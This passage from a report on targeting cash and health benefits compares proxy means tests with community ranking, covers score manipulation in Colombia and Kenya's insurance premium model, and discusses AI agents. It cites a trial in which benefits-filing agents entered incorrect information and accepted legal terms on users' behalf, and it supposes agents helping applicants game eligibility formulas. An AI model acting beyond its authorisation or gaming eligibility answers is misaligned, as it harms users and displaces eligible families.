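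The methods differed much more in how residents judged them. Comment boxes collected an average of 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood under the PMT, 1.1 under the hybrid and 0.6 under the community method. About 57 percent of neighbourhood heads considered the PMT appropriate, compared with 76 percent for the hybrid and 94 percent for the community method. When asked to correct the list, residents of community-method neighbourhoods wanted to add and remove fewer households.

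### Testing for elite capture

Governments often prefer formulas because they fear elite capture, in which local leaders steer benefits to themselves, their relatives and their friends. Alatas and colleagues tested for elite capture in two ways.

The researchers first varied who attended the meetings. In about half of the community and hybrid neighbourhoods, the facilitators invited everyone. In the rest, the neighbourhood head chose a few people to attend, usually including teachers or religious leaders. If leaders had been diverting the money, the small meetings should have made this easier and led to more errors, but the error rates were almost the same in both kinds of meeting.

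Leaders could still have dominated both kinds of meeting, so the researchers checked whether leaders and their relatives were more likely to get the money when residents chose than when the formula did. This group was about 7 percentage points less likely to get it when residents chose. In the small meetings the difference was 2.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence about a single $3 payment under a new procedure, but weaker evidence about a permanent programme. The research network J-PAL warns in its summary, *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia*, that people may learn to manipulate the ranking if it is repeated.

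Tiredness may have caused more errors than favouritism. The meetings considered households in random order, so the researchers could compare those ranked early with those ranked late. The error rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower for the first household than for those in the second half of the meeting. At the start, residents were slightly more accurate than the PMT. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that some of the community method's extra errors came from the length of the task.

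The lack of elite capture also helps to explain the hybrid's poor results, because its second step was meant to screen out leaders' friends and few had been listed. The hybrid was as inaccurate as the community method, much less popular, and the most expensive of the three at $166 per village, compared with $146 for the PMT and $65 for the community method. Alatas and colleagues suggest reversing the order, so that a PMT produces the list and residents add very poor households that it missed.

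### A different concept of poverty

If leaders did not distort the rankings, there are two possible reasons why residents disagreed with the consumption survey. They may not have known how much their neighbours consumed, or they may have known and ranked by something else.

To separate the two, the researchers collected other measures of welfare before the programme began. Surveyed households privately ranked eight of their neighbours from poorest to richest. The neighbourhood head did the same, and each household placed itself on a six-step ladder from poor to rich. The table gives the rank correlation of each method's list with these measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

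| Measure of welfare | PMT | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' views of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The PMT performs best on consumption and worst on every other measure. Its lead on consumption is also much smaller than the community method's lead in the two rows below.

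Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents mostly had a different idea of what makes a household poor. They can't rule out that residents lacked some of the formula's information, but ignorance doesn't explain the results well. Residents' private rankings helped predict consumption even after the researchers accounted for the PMT score, so residents knew things about their neighbours' spending that the formula did not capture. Nearly all the traits in the formula also predicted residents' rankings in sensible directions.

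Residents ranked some households as poorer than others with the same consumption per person. In the meetings, they ranked widows about 11 percentile points poorer than other households. They ranked large families as better off than small ones, probably because more people share a stove and a roof. They also ranked households as richer if they had ties to local leaders or kept more of their savings in a bank, both of which help in a bad year. In the private rankings, but not in the meetings, they also rated families with a disabled or seriously ill member as poorer.

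Much of this concerns what a household could earn or fall back on, whereas consumption measures only what it spends now. Residents ranked ethnic minorities as slightly poorer, which made them more likely to be paid, and the rankings showed no sign of prejudice against them. Residents also ranked families that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol as poorer, so those families were not punished for that spending.

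These views were widely shared. Afternoon meetings drew more women than evening ones, and the small meetings consisted mostly of local leaders, but neither difference in attendance affected how closely the lists matched any of the four measures.

### Is it an error?

On the government's definition, the residents made more mistakes than the formula. But the definition was itself a choice, and Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010), in *Targeting the Poor*, the working-paper version of the study, set out formally what was at stake. Simplified slightly, the two sides try to maximize different totals:

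Government: sum of *λ* × *u*(consumption)

Community: sum of *μ* × *v*(consumption, other circumstances)

Here *u* and *v* are measures of household welfare, and *λ* and *μ* are the weights each side gives to different households. Residents may favour a widow because they think she is worse off than her spending suggests, which is a disagreement about *u* and *v*. They may also think widows deserve more help than other households at the same level of welfare, which is a disagreement about the weights.

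The distinction matters because the government wants to help people whose lives are hard, and uses consumption as a stand-in for hardship, which it can't observe directly. If residents judge hardship better than a consumption survey does, their list may be closer to what the government wants than a list that follows its consumption measure perfectly, but it may not be if they simply have different sympathies.

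Households' self-assessments are the best evidence for the first reading. People know their own circumstances, and their self-assessments correlated more strongly with their neighbours' rankings (0.45) than with their measured consumption (0.26). This isn't decisive, since neighbours share ideas about status and may apply them to themselves too.

A large advantage of using consumption as the standard is that it allows comparisons between places. A community ranking shows who is poorest in a neighbourhood, but not whether the poorest household there is worse off than an average one elsewhere. The experiment's results did not reflect this advantage because every neighbourhood had a fixed quota. Alatas and colleagues calculated that the PMT's lead would grow from 3 to 6 percentage points if its scores could be used to compare households across neighbourhoods. A ministry that has to divide money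 among thousands of villages needs a common measure, which community rankings do not provide.

The Indonesian evidence therefore shows that the eligibility specification left out things that residents broadly agreed were part of being poor. It doesn't show that a national programme should adopt the residents' definition. But calling the whole three-point gap an error assumes that consumption was the right measure of poverty, and the experiment gives good reason to doubt that.

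### Committees and formulas in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar experiment in 318 villages in Niger. Much more was at stake because recipients got about $20 a month for two years, or $480 in total, in villages where 85 percent of households were below the national poverty line. The programme had places for about 43 percent of households.

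One group of villages used a PMT. Another used a formula designed to find households likely to run short of food in the lean season, the months before the harvest. In the third group, each village formed three committees of five people: one of local leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and a mixed one without leaders. Each committee separately ranked the households by their ability to meet basic needs all year. The programme then averaged each household's three ranks, leaving out any rank that was far from the other two.

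| Recipients chosen by | PMT | Committees | Food-security formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the national poverty line | 93% | 85% | 88% |
| Yearly consumption per person (thousand CFA francs) | 103 | 118 | 114 |
| Short of food at harvest time | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| Among the poorest in neighbours' rankings | 59% | 62% | 52% |
| Among the poorest in their own view | 59% | 64% | 57% |

The PMT was again the most accurate at selecting households with low consumption. In the committee villages, recipients were no more likely to be below the poverty line than the households the committees passed over, so on that measure the committees did no better than a lottery. However, their recipients had fewer possessions and less livestock than other households, and neighbours were much more likely to consider them poor, which shows that the committees did not choose at random.

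Unlike in Indonesia, the PMT matched local opinion about as well as the committees did. This may be because people in these villages judge poverty largely by animals and belongings, which are the kind of traits a PMT measures. A formula fitted to consumption can match what neighbours think in one country but not in another, and its consumption statistics don't indicate which will happen.

The researchers couldn't test whether the food-security formula identified the households it was designed to find, because they had to do their survey around the harvest, when hunger is less common and affects different people. They found only that it didn't help identify households short of food at harvest time.

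The PMT was somewhat more likely than the committees to wrongly exclude families hit by droughts, illness or other shocks. Differences between the registry data and a more careful survey of the same households may have raised the PMT's inclusion error by up to 6 percentage points. Refitting the formula to fresh local data reduced that error by less than one point, so better data entry would probably have helped more than a better model in this case.

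### How several committees limited manipulation

In Niger, some committee members favoured themselves. Premand and Schnitzer accounted for how poor each household was and compared members' households with others in each committee's ranking and in the combined list.

| Ranking | Extra chance of selection for members' households |
|---|---|
| Women's committee | 3 points (not significant) |
| Leaders' committee | 14 points |
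| Mixed committee | 20 points |
| Combined list | 8 points (weakly significant) |

A member who pushed their own household down one list had no control over the other two, so combining the rankings reduced the favouritism but did not remove it. The researchers found no sign that members favoured their relatives, and excluding members' households from the calculation did not significantly change the accuracy of the selection.

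Combining the committees' lists also made up for gaps in what each committee knew. The average household was known to 73 percent of the other households surveyed in its village. Single committees often overlooked poor households that few people knew. Depending on the committee, a household that everybody knew was 32 to 38 percentage points less likely to be wrongly excluded than one that nobody knew. In the combined list, how well known a household was no longer affected its chance of wrongful exclusion.

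Premand and Schnitzer also report that the combined list missed 42 percent of the target group, while single committees missed 53 to 55 percent. This gain may be overstated, because their own data on who received the transfer imply that the combined list missed about 55 percent, unless the two calculations use different cut-offs. There is stronger evidence that committees offset each other's biases than that they made the final list more accurate.

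The design differs from the Indonesian hybrid in that all three committees judged every household, so one committee's oversight did not by itself exclude a household. Each committee also drew on a different circle of acquaintances, an advantage that copies of one AI agent reading the same file would lack.

As a final check, staff presented each list to the village for approval, whichever method had produced it. The check had almost no effect, because villagers approved more than 99 percent of the households. Field reports suggest that people avoided objecting in public. An agency that took these approvals as proof of accuracy would have wrongly concluded that all three methods were nearly perfect.

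### Who considers the selection fair

Villagers in Niger did not share the Indonesian preference for community selection. Satisfaction was high under every method and depended mainly on whether a person had been selected. Ninety-four percent of recipients wanted the same method used again, compared with 71 percent of non-recipients.

In the committee villages, 65 percent of people who were left out wanted to repeat the method. Support was 7 percentage points higher for the PMT and 11 points higher for the food-security formula. Yet people left out in PMT villages were 12 points more likely than those in committee villages to say that a household that wasn't poor had been selected. They seem to have accepted a process they considered less accurate, perhaps because nobody in the village controlled it. Almost half of all respondents thought that committee members might try to benefit themselves,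 and the rankings suggest that this concern was justified.

The reason elite capture appeared in Niger but not in Indonesia is uncertain. The payment in Niger was 160 times larger, which gave committee members more reason to cheat, but the countries also differ in poverty, inequality and how well villagers know one another.

Perceptions of fairness vary just as much elsewhere. In a World Bank policy note, *Targeting in Ultra-Poor Settings*, Schnitzer, Della Guardia and Lake (2022) compared how non-recipients of seven programmes viewed the selection process. The share who considered it fair ranged from 38 percent for a community-based method in Senegal to 90 percent for a public lottery in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A lottery selects people without regard to poverty, but everyone can understand why they lost. In Chad, where a PMT chose 40 percent of households in villages where almost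 everyone was poor, residents could not tell why some had been selected, and one recipient reported accusations of favouritism.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a method finds the right people. But it does affect whether a programme can operate, as the Indonesian officials showed when they refused to take part.

### Nine programmes in the Sahel

Schnitzer and Stoeffler (2024), in *Targeting Social Safety Nets*, analysed household data from nine programmes in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Their results also support the point that the best method depends on the measure. The comparison is not randomised, so it is weaker evidence about what causes the differences between methods, but it covers selection as agencies carried it out in several countries.

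The PMT did better than community selection when the researchers measured success by consumption per person. According to the policy note by Schnitzer and colleagues, the median PMT scheme gave the poorest households 20 percent more than a lottery would have, while the median community scheme gave them 6 percent more.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for how far households were below the poverty line. In these villages most people are poor and live on similar amounts, so the households a good formula selects are only slightly worse off than those it leaves out. On food security, most schemes of either kind did no better than a lottery.

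| Measure of success | Ranking of methods in the Sahel |
|---|---|
| Reaching the lowest consumption per person | PMT ahead of community selection, both ahead of a lottery |
| Reducing the depth of poverty | Little difference between PMT, community selection and a lottery |
| Reaching households short of food | No clear winner, and most schemes no better than a lottery |

An agency could truthfully describe the same proxy means test as the best method available or as no better than chance. As in Ethiopia, the shortage of places matters far more than the method, because cash programmes in the region typically cover less than 5 percent of people, while poverty rates are around 40 percent or higher.

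### An AI agent that follows the wrong measure

None of these experiments used AI. They compared fixed formulas with people, so they can't show how accurately an agent would select households or whether villagers would accept its decisions. But they do point to a failure that a reference survey would miss. An agent could follow a consumption rule exactly and still leave out people whom their neighbours and the agent's sponsors regard as poor, and the survey wouldn't reveal this because it measures consumption too. A survey would reveal the failure in the earlier example of the old-age pension, which followed its rule exactly and reached no poor people.

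Suppose a ministry instructs an agent to find the households with the lowest consumption per person, and the agent does this perfectly. A widow and a married couple with the same consumption per person get the same priority, although Indonesian villagers would have put the widow first. An audit against a consumption survey would find no errors. If the agent instead moved the widow up the list after reading about her widowhood in a case note, the same audit would record this as an error.

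Agents add an uncertainty that formulas don't have, because an agent will produce a list from an instruction as vague as "select the neediest families", while a PMT can't run until someone chooses a measure. The villagers' concept of poverty came from living next to the people they ranked, but an agent's would come from its training and instructions, and might match neither the ministry's concept nor the village's. The experiments can't be used to predict which of the two, if either, it would match.

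Agencies could find out at little cost by adding two questions from the Indonesian study to the reference survey. One asks people to rank a few neighbours, and the other asks them to place themselves on a ladder from poorest to richest. Agencies could then compare an agent's list with consumption, neighbours' rankings and people's views of their own poverty. If agents told to minimise error in predicting consumption matched neighbours' rankings as closely as the Indonesian meetings did, at about 0.75, the concern would be much weaker. If they matched consumption well but neighbours' rankings poorly, the ministry would have to decide whose definition of poverty the programme should use, which more accurate predictions of consumption would not settle.

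## What happens to an eligibility rule after it is announced

A back-test covers a single moment, but programmes use the formula for years. In that time, officials and applicants learn which answers lead to a payment, and some change the answers. Families also grow, move and lose jobs, while the formula's weights stay the same.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia began building a national register of poor households in the early 1990s and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted average of answers about utilities, housing, family members and education. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers.

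Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in towns and cities. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the distribution of scores had no clear break at the cut-off of 47. From 1998, families' scores clustered just below the cut-off, and the break grew over the following years.

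A recession in 1999 probably made more families poor, but that would not explain a break in the scores at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also calculated the same score from independent household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to cheat, and found no break in any of them.

To find out who was responsible, researchers searched for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. This flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97 percent were below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were recorded on a single day with a score of 31. Their records showed the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. Neighbours copying one another could hardly have produced these records, which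 suggests that someone in charge of the data did.

The motive seems to have been votes. The break at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only among interviews from the six months before an election. Households may have cheated too, reportedly by hiding their possessions or borrowing children.

In most cases the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the scores from them. An audit that recalculated the scores from the files would have missed most of the manipulation.

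Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have qualified. Some of them may have been poor people whom the formula had scored too high, in which case cheating corrected a design error, but the data can't show how many.

### Asking Indonesians about their televisions

Households could also respond to a formula by doing without the things it counts, which would be worse than lying if they gave up a phone or a decent toilet. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested this in Indonesia's 2015 targeting census, which covered 25 million households. They randomly assigned the 34 provinces to different versions of the questionnaire. Some asked about flat-screen televisions and others about the number of rooms. Some asked about mobile phone SIM cards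 and others about modern toilets.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. The other three questions had no detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared a year later.

Television sales would have had to fall by 61 percent to explain the drop in reported ownership, but according to sales records they did not fall at all. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96 percent of the drop came from changes in reporting. Televisions are easier to hide from an enumerator than rooms or toilets, and the researchers estimate that denying one would also have improved a household's chance of qualifying more than changing any of the other three answers.

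These false answers appeared in a survey that had no role in choosing recipients. Governments use such surveys to measure poverty and to fit new formulas, so a family that does not report its television can also distort the weights in the next formula.

### Why the responses differed

| | Colombia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew the weights | Municipal officials, after July 1997 | A few staff in the capital |
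| Who recorded the answers | Municipalities led by elected mayors | The national statistics agency |
| What was at stake | Health insurance for families, votes for politicians | Possible future benefits for families |
| What researchers measured | Scores in the register itself | Answers to a later survey, and sales |
| Response | Mass changes to answers, aimed at the cut-off | A temporary drop in reported televisions |

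The countries differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The timing within Colombia is more informative. Municipalities had handled the forms since 1994, and mayors had always wanted votes. Before they had the formula, many held extra interviews around elections. At that time, much of the public believed an interview was enough to qualify. They began aiming at the cut-off once they had the formula, but by then the public had also learned that the score mattered.

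The Indonesian result doesn't show that households answered the census honestly. Researchers had nothing to compare those answers with, because the census didn't ask about televisions in the other provinces. The added questions also never entered the formula, so no household gained a benefit by denying that it owned a television, and neighbours had no such example to copy.

Households can manipulate scores without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that families in Georgia did this, and that scores there also bunched at a benefit threshold. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating that version too.

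### Scoring that allows for faking

When an agency keeps its formula secret, families have trouble contesting mistakes because they can't learn how it scored them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, propose a formula that should still work after an agency publishes it, because it gives less weight to traits that are easy to fake.

They assume that people change a trait until a further change would cost more than it earns. In its simplest form, the model is:

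recorded trait = true trait + (skill at gaming × weight) ÷ cost of faking

Unlike ordinary regression, which chooses the weights that best fit people's true traits, the new method chooses the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them.

The researchers tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 people who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. They first measured how hard each habit was to fake by paying people to change one habit at a time, for example 3 shillings for every text sent. Then they offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use looked like that of a high earner or someone with another trait, such as high intelligence. They randomly varied the formula used to judge participants and whether participants could see its weights.

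The standard formula for high earners added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Texts were much easier to manipulate, with an estimated cost of 0.035 against 0.591 for calls. For a person of ordinary skill, the model therefore predicts about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035) but only one more call. The new formula kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on texts by almost three quarters.

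The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged across the different characteristics. The average payment was about $3.

| | Standard formula | Manipulation-proof formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a reason to fake | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, weights secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, weights published | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The new formula was about 1 percent less accurate than the standard one when nobody was faking, and 13 percent more accurate when participants knew the weights. Publishing the new formula led to an error of $4.31, which was 8 percent higher than the $4.00 error from keeping the standard formula secret.

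This is encouraging, but it is very different from a test on household registers. Phone habits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income, whereas a typical PMT explains roughly half of the variation in consumption. An agency would also need to know what it costs families to fake each trait. It might be able to ask experts, whose guesses of these costs for the Kenyan phone habits had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

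The method would probably reduce the weight on televisions more than the weight on roofs, which enumerators can see. It would have done little to stop Colombia's officials from manipulating the register, because anyone who can edit a record can change the entry for a roof as easily as the entry for a television. Protecting the register from officials requires controlling who enters the data.

Governments could also stop using household traits and select by location alone, which leaves less room for gaming. For 34 countries, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that this would add 45 percent to the cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent.

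### How fast formulas and records age

A PMT loses accuracy over time even if everyone answers honestly. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured the loss using repeated surveys of the same households over several years in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. They built formulas from earlier rounds, applied them to old or new household data, and compared the selections with consumption in later rounds.

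For a programme that covers 30 percent of households, an up-to-date proxy means test (PMT) had an error of 37.1 percent. When both the formula and the data aged, the error rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 46 percent after five years, compared with 70 percent for a lottery. The yearly increase ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda.

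Two things go wrong as a PMT ages. The household data become outdated as families change, and the weights become outdated as the link between traits and consumption changes. A television may indicate wealth in one decade and very little in the next. Aiken and colleagues estimated that old data add 1.85 points a year and an old formula 0.65. Their estimates imply roughly these increases after five years:

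| Household data | Formula | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Five years old | 3 points |
| Five years old | Current | 9 points |
| Five years old | Five years old | 8.5 points |

The last two rows are surprising. Updating the formula alone brings no gain, apparently because weights fitted to today's households work poorly on old records. Aiken and colleagues also found that the two effects partly offset each other, and stress that the formula and data should come from the same period.

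Household records go out of date quickly. In one study in Rwanda, 87 percent of households changed size within four years. The problem also occurs in rich countries. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026) found that stored household groupings in a US voter register were exactly right for only about a third of people after eight years.

Programmes typically update their PMTs every five to eight years, partly because updating is expensive. In the median country, a new round of household interviews costs about $31 million, and a new consumption survey to refit the formula costs $1.3 million. Aiken and colleagues weighed these costs against the benefits that go to the wrong households, and concluded that most real programmes should update both the household data and the formula every one to three years. Programmes that pay very little could reasonably wait six to ten years.

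These figures come from a preliminary draft and cover only households that stayed in every survey round, which leaves out newly formed families. A study in Burkina Faso found a similar loss of 2 points a year, but studies in Bolivia and Sri Lanka found little loss over one to three years.

### Applicants with agents of their own

To fit their answers to a rule, applicants have to learn the rule and work out what to change. AI agents could make both easier. This is an inference from the evidence on people, since none of these experiments gave applicants an agent.

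A PMT with 30 traits has 31 unknown numbers, a weight for each trait and a constant. If the office tells families their scores, anyone with the answers and scores of 31 sufficiently different families can calculate the formula. If the office reveals only who qualified, the calculation takes many more cases. A single family could never collect that many, but a company whose agent files thousands of applications could.

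Knowing a rule's weights seems to help people adjust their behavior to it. In Nairobi, participants who were told only to act like high earners often changed their phone use in the wrong direction. Those who saw the weights came closer, although both results were noisy. An agent that worked out the weights could give its user the same advantage.

How far applicants can exploit a published rule depends on how the office checks their answers. An applicant can easily deny owning a television on an online form, but an enumerator who visits will still see a brick house. Answers that nobody checks should therefore be the first to become less useful for identifying poor households.

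Unequal access to agents could do more damage than widespread use. In the model from the Kenyan study, if everyone shifts a trait by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. If only some families have agents, they move ahead of equally poor families without them and, in a programme with a fixed number of places, displace them. Universal access would not solve the problem for yes-or-no questions, because if every family denies owning a television, the office cannot use the answer to distinguish poorer families from richer ones.

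Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* provides some direct evidence on whether agents can file applications. It describes a US benefits company's trial of leading agents on applications for SNAP, the federal food aid programme. The agents found the right websites, uploaded documents and noticed discrepancies, but they also entered incorrect information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. The trial did not test whether agents would adjust answers to fit a score, and their mistakes could just as easily make an eligible family lose its benefit.

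Propel wants agencies to identify and track applications that agents helped to prepare. An agency that did so could repeat the Colombian test by checking whether those applications' scores pile up just below the cut-off. If the programme published its weights and did not check answers, a smooth distribution would be evidence against the concern. A pile-up would need further investigation, because an agent may also help an honest family remember to report something.

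Replacing the formula with an agent would not necessarily make the rule harder to learn. If the agency used a commercially available model, applicants could test different versions of an application on the same model before filing.

### Current data and an old formula

Automated checks against government databases could keep some household records current between interviews. The estimates above suggest that if these checks kept every trait current, a five-year-old formula would add about 3 points of error instead of 8.5. But tax, land and benefit registers hold few of the traits in a PMT, and they miss most informal work. Aiken and colleagues did not test records that mix current and old data, such as this month's benefit payments and a five-year-old description of the house.

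Asking families the same questions again also helps little after a sudden loss. Researchers at the World Bank found that housing, assets and education barely change when a shock reduces a family's welfare, so even sophisticated models that rely on them miss the drop. A death register or a payroll database might reveal the shock, but the agency would need a new survey that records both the shock and the family's consumption to work out how much weight to give it in a formula.

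An AI agent could use such information without a fitted weight by relying on its general knowledge of how a death or a lost job affects a family. That knowledge would become outdated too, since the agent learned it from text written before its training ended. A newer version of the model might be more current, but it could also judge the same family differently from the older version, so the eligibility rule could change without anyone at the agency deciding to change it.

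## Automated selection in Kenya, Indonesia and South Africa

Some governments already use software to make or prepare such decisions about most of their population. Kenya uses a formula to set the price of health insurance, Indonesia ranks every family in the country, and South Africa checks grant applicants against official databases. Journalists, researchers, ombudsmen and a court have examined these systems' mistakes.

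### Kenya's health insurance premiums

Kenya launched its Social Health Authority in October 2024 to replace an insurance fund that had fallen deeply into debt. Under the old fund, informal workers could join for a flat 500 shillings a month. They must now register and pay 2.75 percent of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings. But 83 percent of Kenya's workers are informal and have no reliable income records, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, so the authority has to predict what they earn.

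In Kenya, a household with a predicted income of 20,000 shillings a month owes 550 shillings. A household that earns 6,000 shillings owes the minimum of 300 shillings, or 5 percent of its income, even if the prediction is perfect. Above the minimum, every error in predicted income changes the bill, and a prediction that is double the true income doubles it. By contrast, errors far from the cut-off do no harm in a programme that only decides who is in and who is out.

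A PMT makes the prediction from 43 household traits, including the roof, the toilet and whether the family owns a radio. Households enter their answers in an online form, often with a volunteer's help. The authority fitted the formula to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, with separate weights for towns and the countryside. In March 2024 the government published a general equation in its official gazette, but not the list of traits or their weights. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, said the equation was impossible to understand.

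Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, rebuilt the model with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The authority ignored their request for information until the national ombudsman ordered it to respond. In November 2025 it disclosed the traits used and the form of the equation, but still withheld the weights. The journalists obtained the same survey from the statistics bureau, fitted the equation to 80 percent of the households and tested it on the other 20 percent to avoid overstating its accuracy.

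| What the rebuilt model did | Result |
|---|---|
| Variation in consumption explained, towns | 66% |
| Variation in consumption explained, countryside | 46% |
| Households in the poorest 40 percent that it placed above that group | 39% |
| Households in the poorest 25 percent that it placed above that group | More than half |
| Poorest households whose consumption it overpredicted | 80% |
| Wealthiest households whose consumption it underpredicted | More than 60% |

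By the standards of proxy means tests, this is an ordinary model. The exclusion error of 39 percent is just above the 27 to 38 percent that Kidd and Wylde found for four other formulas at the same coverage, and a lottery would miss 60 percent. The overcharging at the bottom and undercharging at the top come from the usual pull of regression predictions toward the average. (Lighthouse Reports concentrated on exclusion because the reform promised health cover for everyone. It defines inclusion error as a share of all non-poor households.)

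When a cash programme overestimates a poor family's consumption, the family goes without aid. In Kenya, the same mistake leads to a bill, and people who don't pay it risk hospitals turning them away or charging them heavily. The same error rate can therefore do more harm in Kenya, where a misjudged family can end up worse off than if the programme didn't exist.

Two households in the survey show how the mistakes arise. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County sometimes skip meals for lack of food. The model raised its estimate of their income partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had completed a year of vocational school. That estimate would set their premium at more than two and a half times the correct amount. A young farmhand in Meru County usually walks four kilometres to work, but she had finished high school and had electricity at home. The model put her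 income at nearly twice its real level.

The same mechanism affects whole groups. Poor households were more likely to be misjudged if they had electricity, if the head had finished secondary school, if most members were women or if they lived in a richer county. Households with these characteristics are less often poor, so the model's higher estimates for them are correct on average, but they lead to overcharging families for whom the characteristic did not bring a higher income.

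### Choosing whom to overcharge

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the early design while at Palladium, a consultancy that advised the health ministry with American funding. He told the journalists that the designers had to choose which mistakes to minimise. They could classify poor households correctly and underestimate the income of more rich ones, or classify rich households correctly and overestimate the income of more poor ones. The government chose the second option.

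Khaoya's reason was that a rich person whose bill is too low "will never own up", while a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal and get it corrected. He is right that people have no incentive to report a bill that is too low, so an authority that relies on complaints will not find those errors.

But the argument works only if poor people realise that their bill is wrong, know how to contest it and win before they need treatment. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, put off registering until she badly broke her leg. She expected to pay the lowest rate, 3,600 shillings a year, but the hospital told her to pay 7,800, a year of premiums at 650 a month. Friends raised less than half of that. The hospital sent her home, and surgeons operated only after she came back a week later, so an appeal that took a month would not have helped her.

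It is also unclear how the government acted on its preference for assessing the rich correctly. The equation that the authority disclosed is ordinary regression, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and the rebuilt version also undercharged most of the wealthiest households. If the government did build this preference into the system, it must have done so in a step that the disclosed equation doesn't include.

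The need for revenue may also have played a part. An engineer who helped build the model recalled that, when revenue forecasts came in, the government asked for a way to make people contribute more. More than 20 million people have registered, and about 5 million of them pay regularly. High bills are a plausible reason the others don't, though people may also not pay because they distrust the authority or cannot find a hospital that accepts its cover.

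### A redesign with two contradictory results

Just before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight reviewed the system for the authority and called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The consultants warned that the survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that economic shocks since 2020 had made it outdated. No newer survey existed, so they tried to compensate for these flaws by changing the model.

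They replaced the single equation with two steps. The first model sorts households into low, middle and high income. A second model, specific to each tier, puts each household into a narrower income band. Fixed rules then correct certain cases. For example, if the head of the household is retired, a housewife or out of work, the household moves to the band for monthly incomes of 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

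The consultants reported a slight overall gain and a 7 percent improvement in predictions for low-income households, a result that Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues also give in Africa Uncensored's summary of the investigation. But Lighthouse Reports built the two-step redesign from the written recommendations and found that it put only 47 percent of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54 percent under the original equation.

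Both results could be correct, because the teams tested on different households. IDinsight had collected new data, while the journalists used the 2021 survey. The fixed rules might suit the newer sample but not the older one. The consultants said that they could not guarantee an improvement or give accuracy figures without current national data. The disagreement shows that nobody had good evidence that the redesign would help poor households across the country.

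The two-step design has a weakness that a single equation lacks. If the first model puts a poor household in the middle tier, the second can assign it only to a middle-income band, so the error remains unless a fixed rule corrects it.

IDinsight delivered its code by the end of September 2024. The authority and Safaricom, the telecoms company that would have helped to install the code, have not said whether they installed it. More than a year later, the authority still said it was using the original equation.

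### How far to trust the rebuild

Lighthouse Reports had the traits and the equation but had to estimate the weights itself. The authority may also have cleaned the data, filled in missing answers or adjusted the predictions afterwards, so the real error rates could be somewhat different. The broad pattern is more certain than the exact percentages, because people who worked on the system described the same bias. The rebuilt model also explains about as much variation as the model in a working paper on the same survey, co-written by one of the researchers involved in the system's early development.

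The test also covers only the formula. Families enter their own answers and may hide a radio or misunderstand a question. The authority says it tries to draw some answers from government databases to prevent this. Since the journalists tested the formula on households from the same survey that they fitted it to, their figures don't reflect any accuracy it has lost since 2021. They did not compare the formula with a flat fee or any other way of setting premiums, so their results can't show that another method would do better.

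The authority did not answer the journalists' questions before publication. It replied in May 2026, as Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports. It called the tool equitable and said that 92 percent of informal households owed 850 shillings a month or less:

| Monthly premium (shillings) | Share of assessed households | Income that this premium implies |
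|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | Up to about 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | About 18,200 to 30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | About 36,400 to 127,200 |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% | Above 127,300 |

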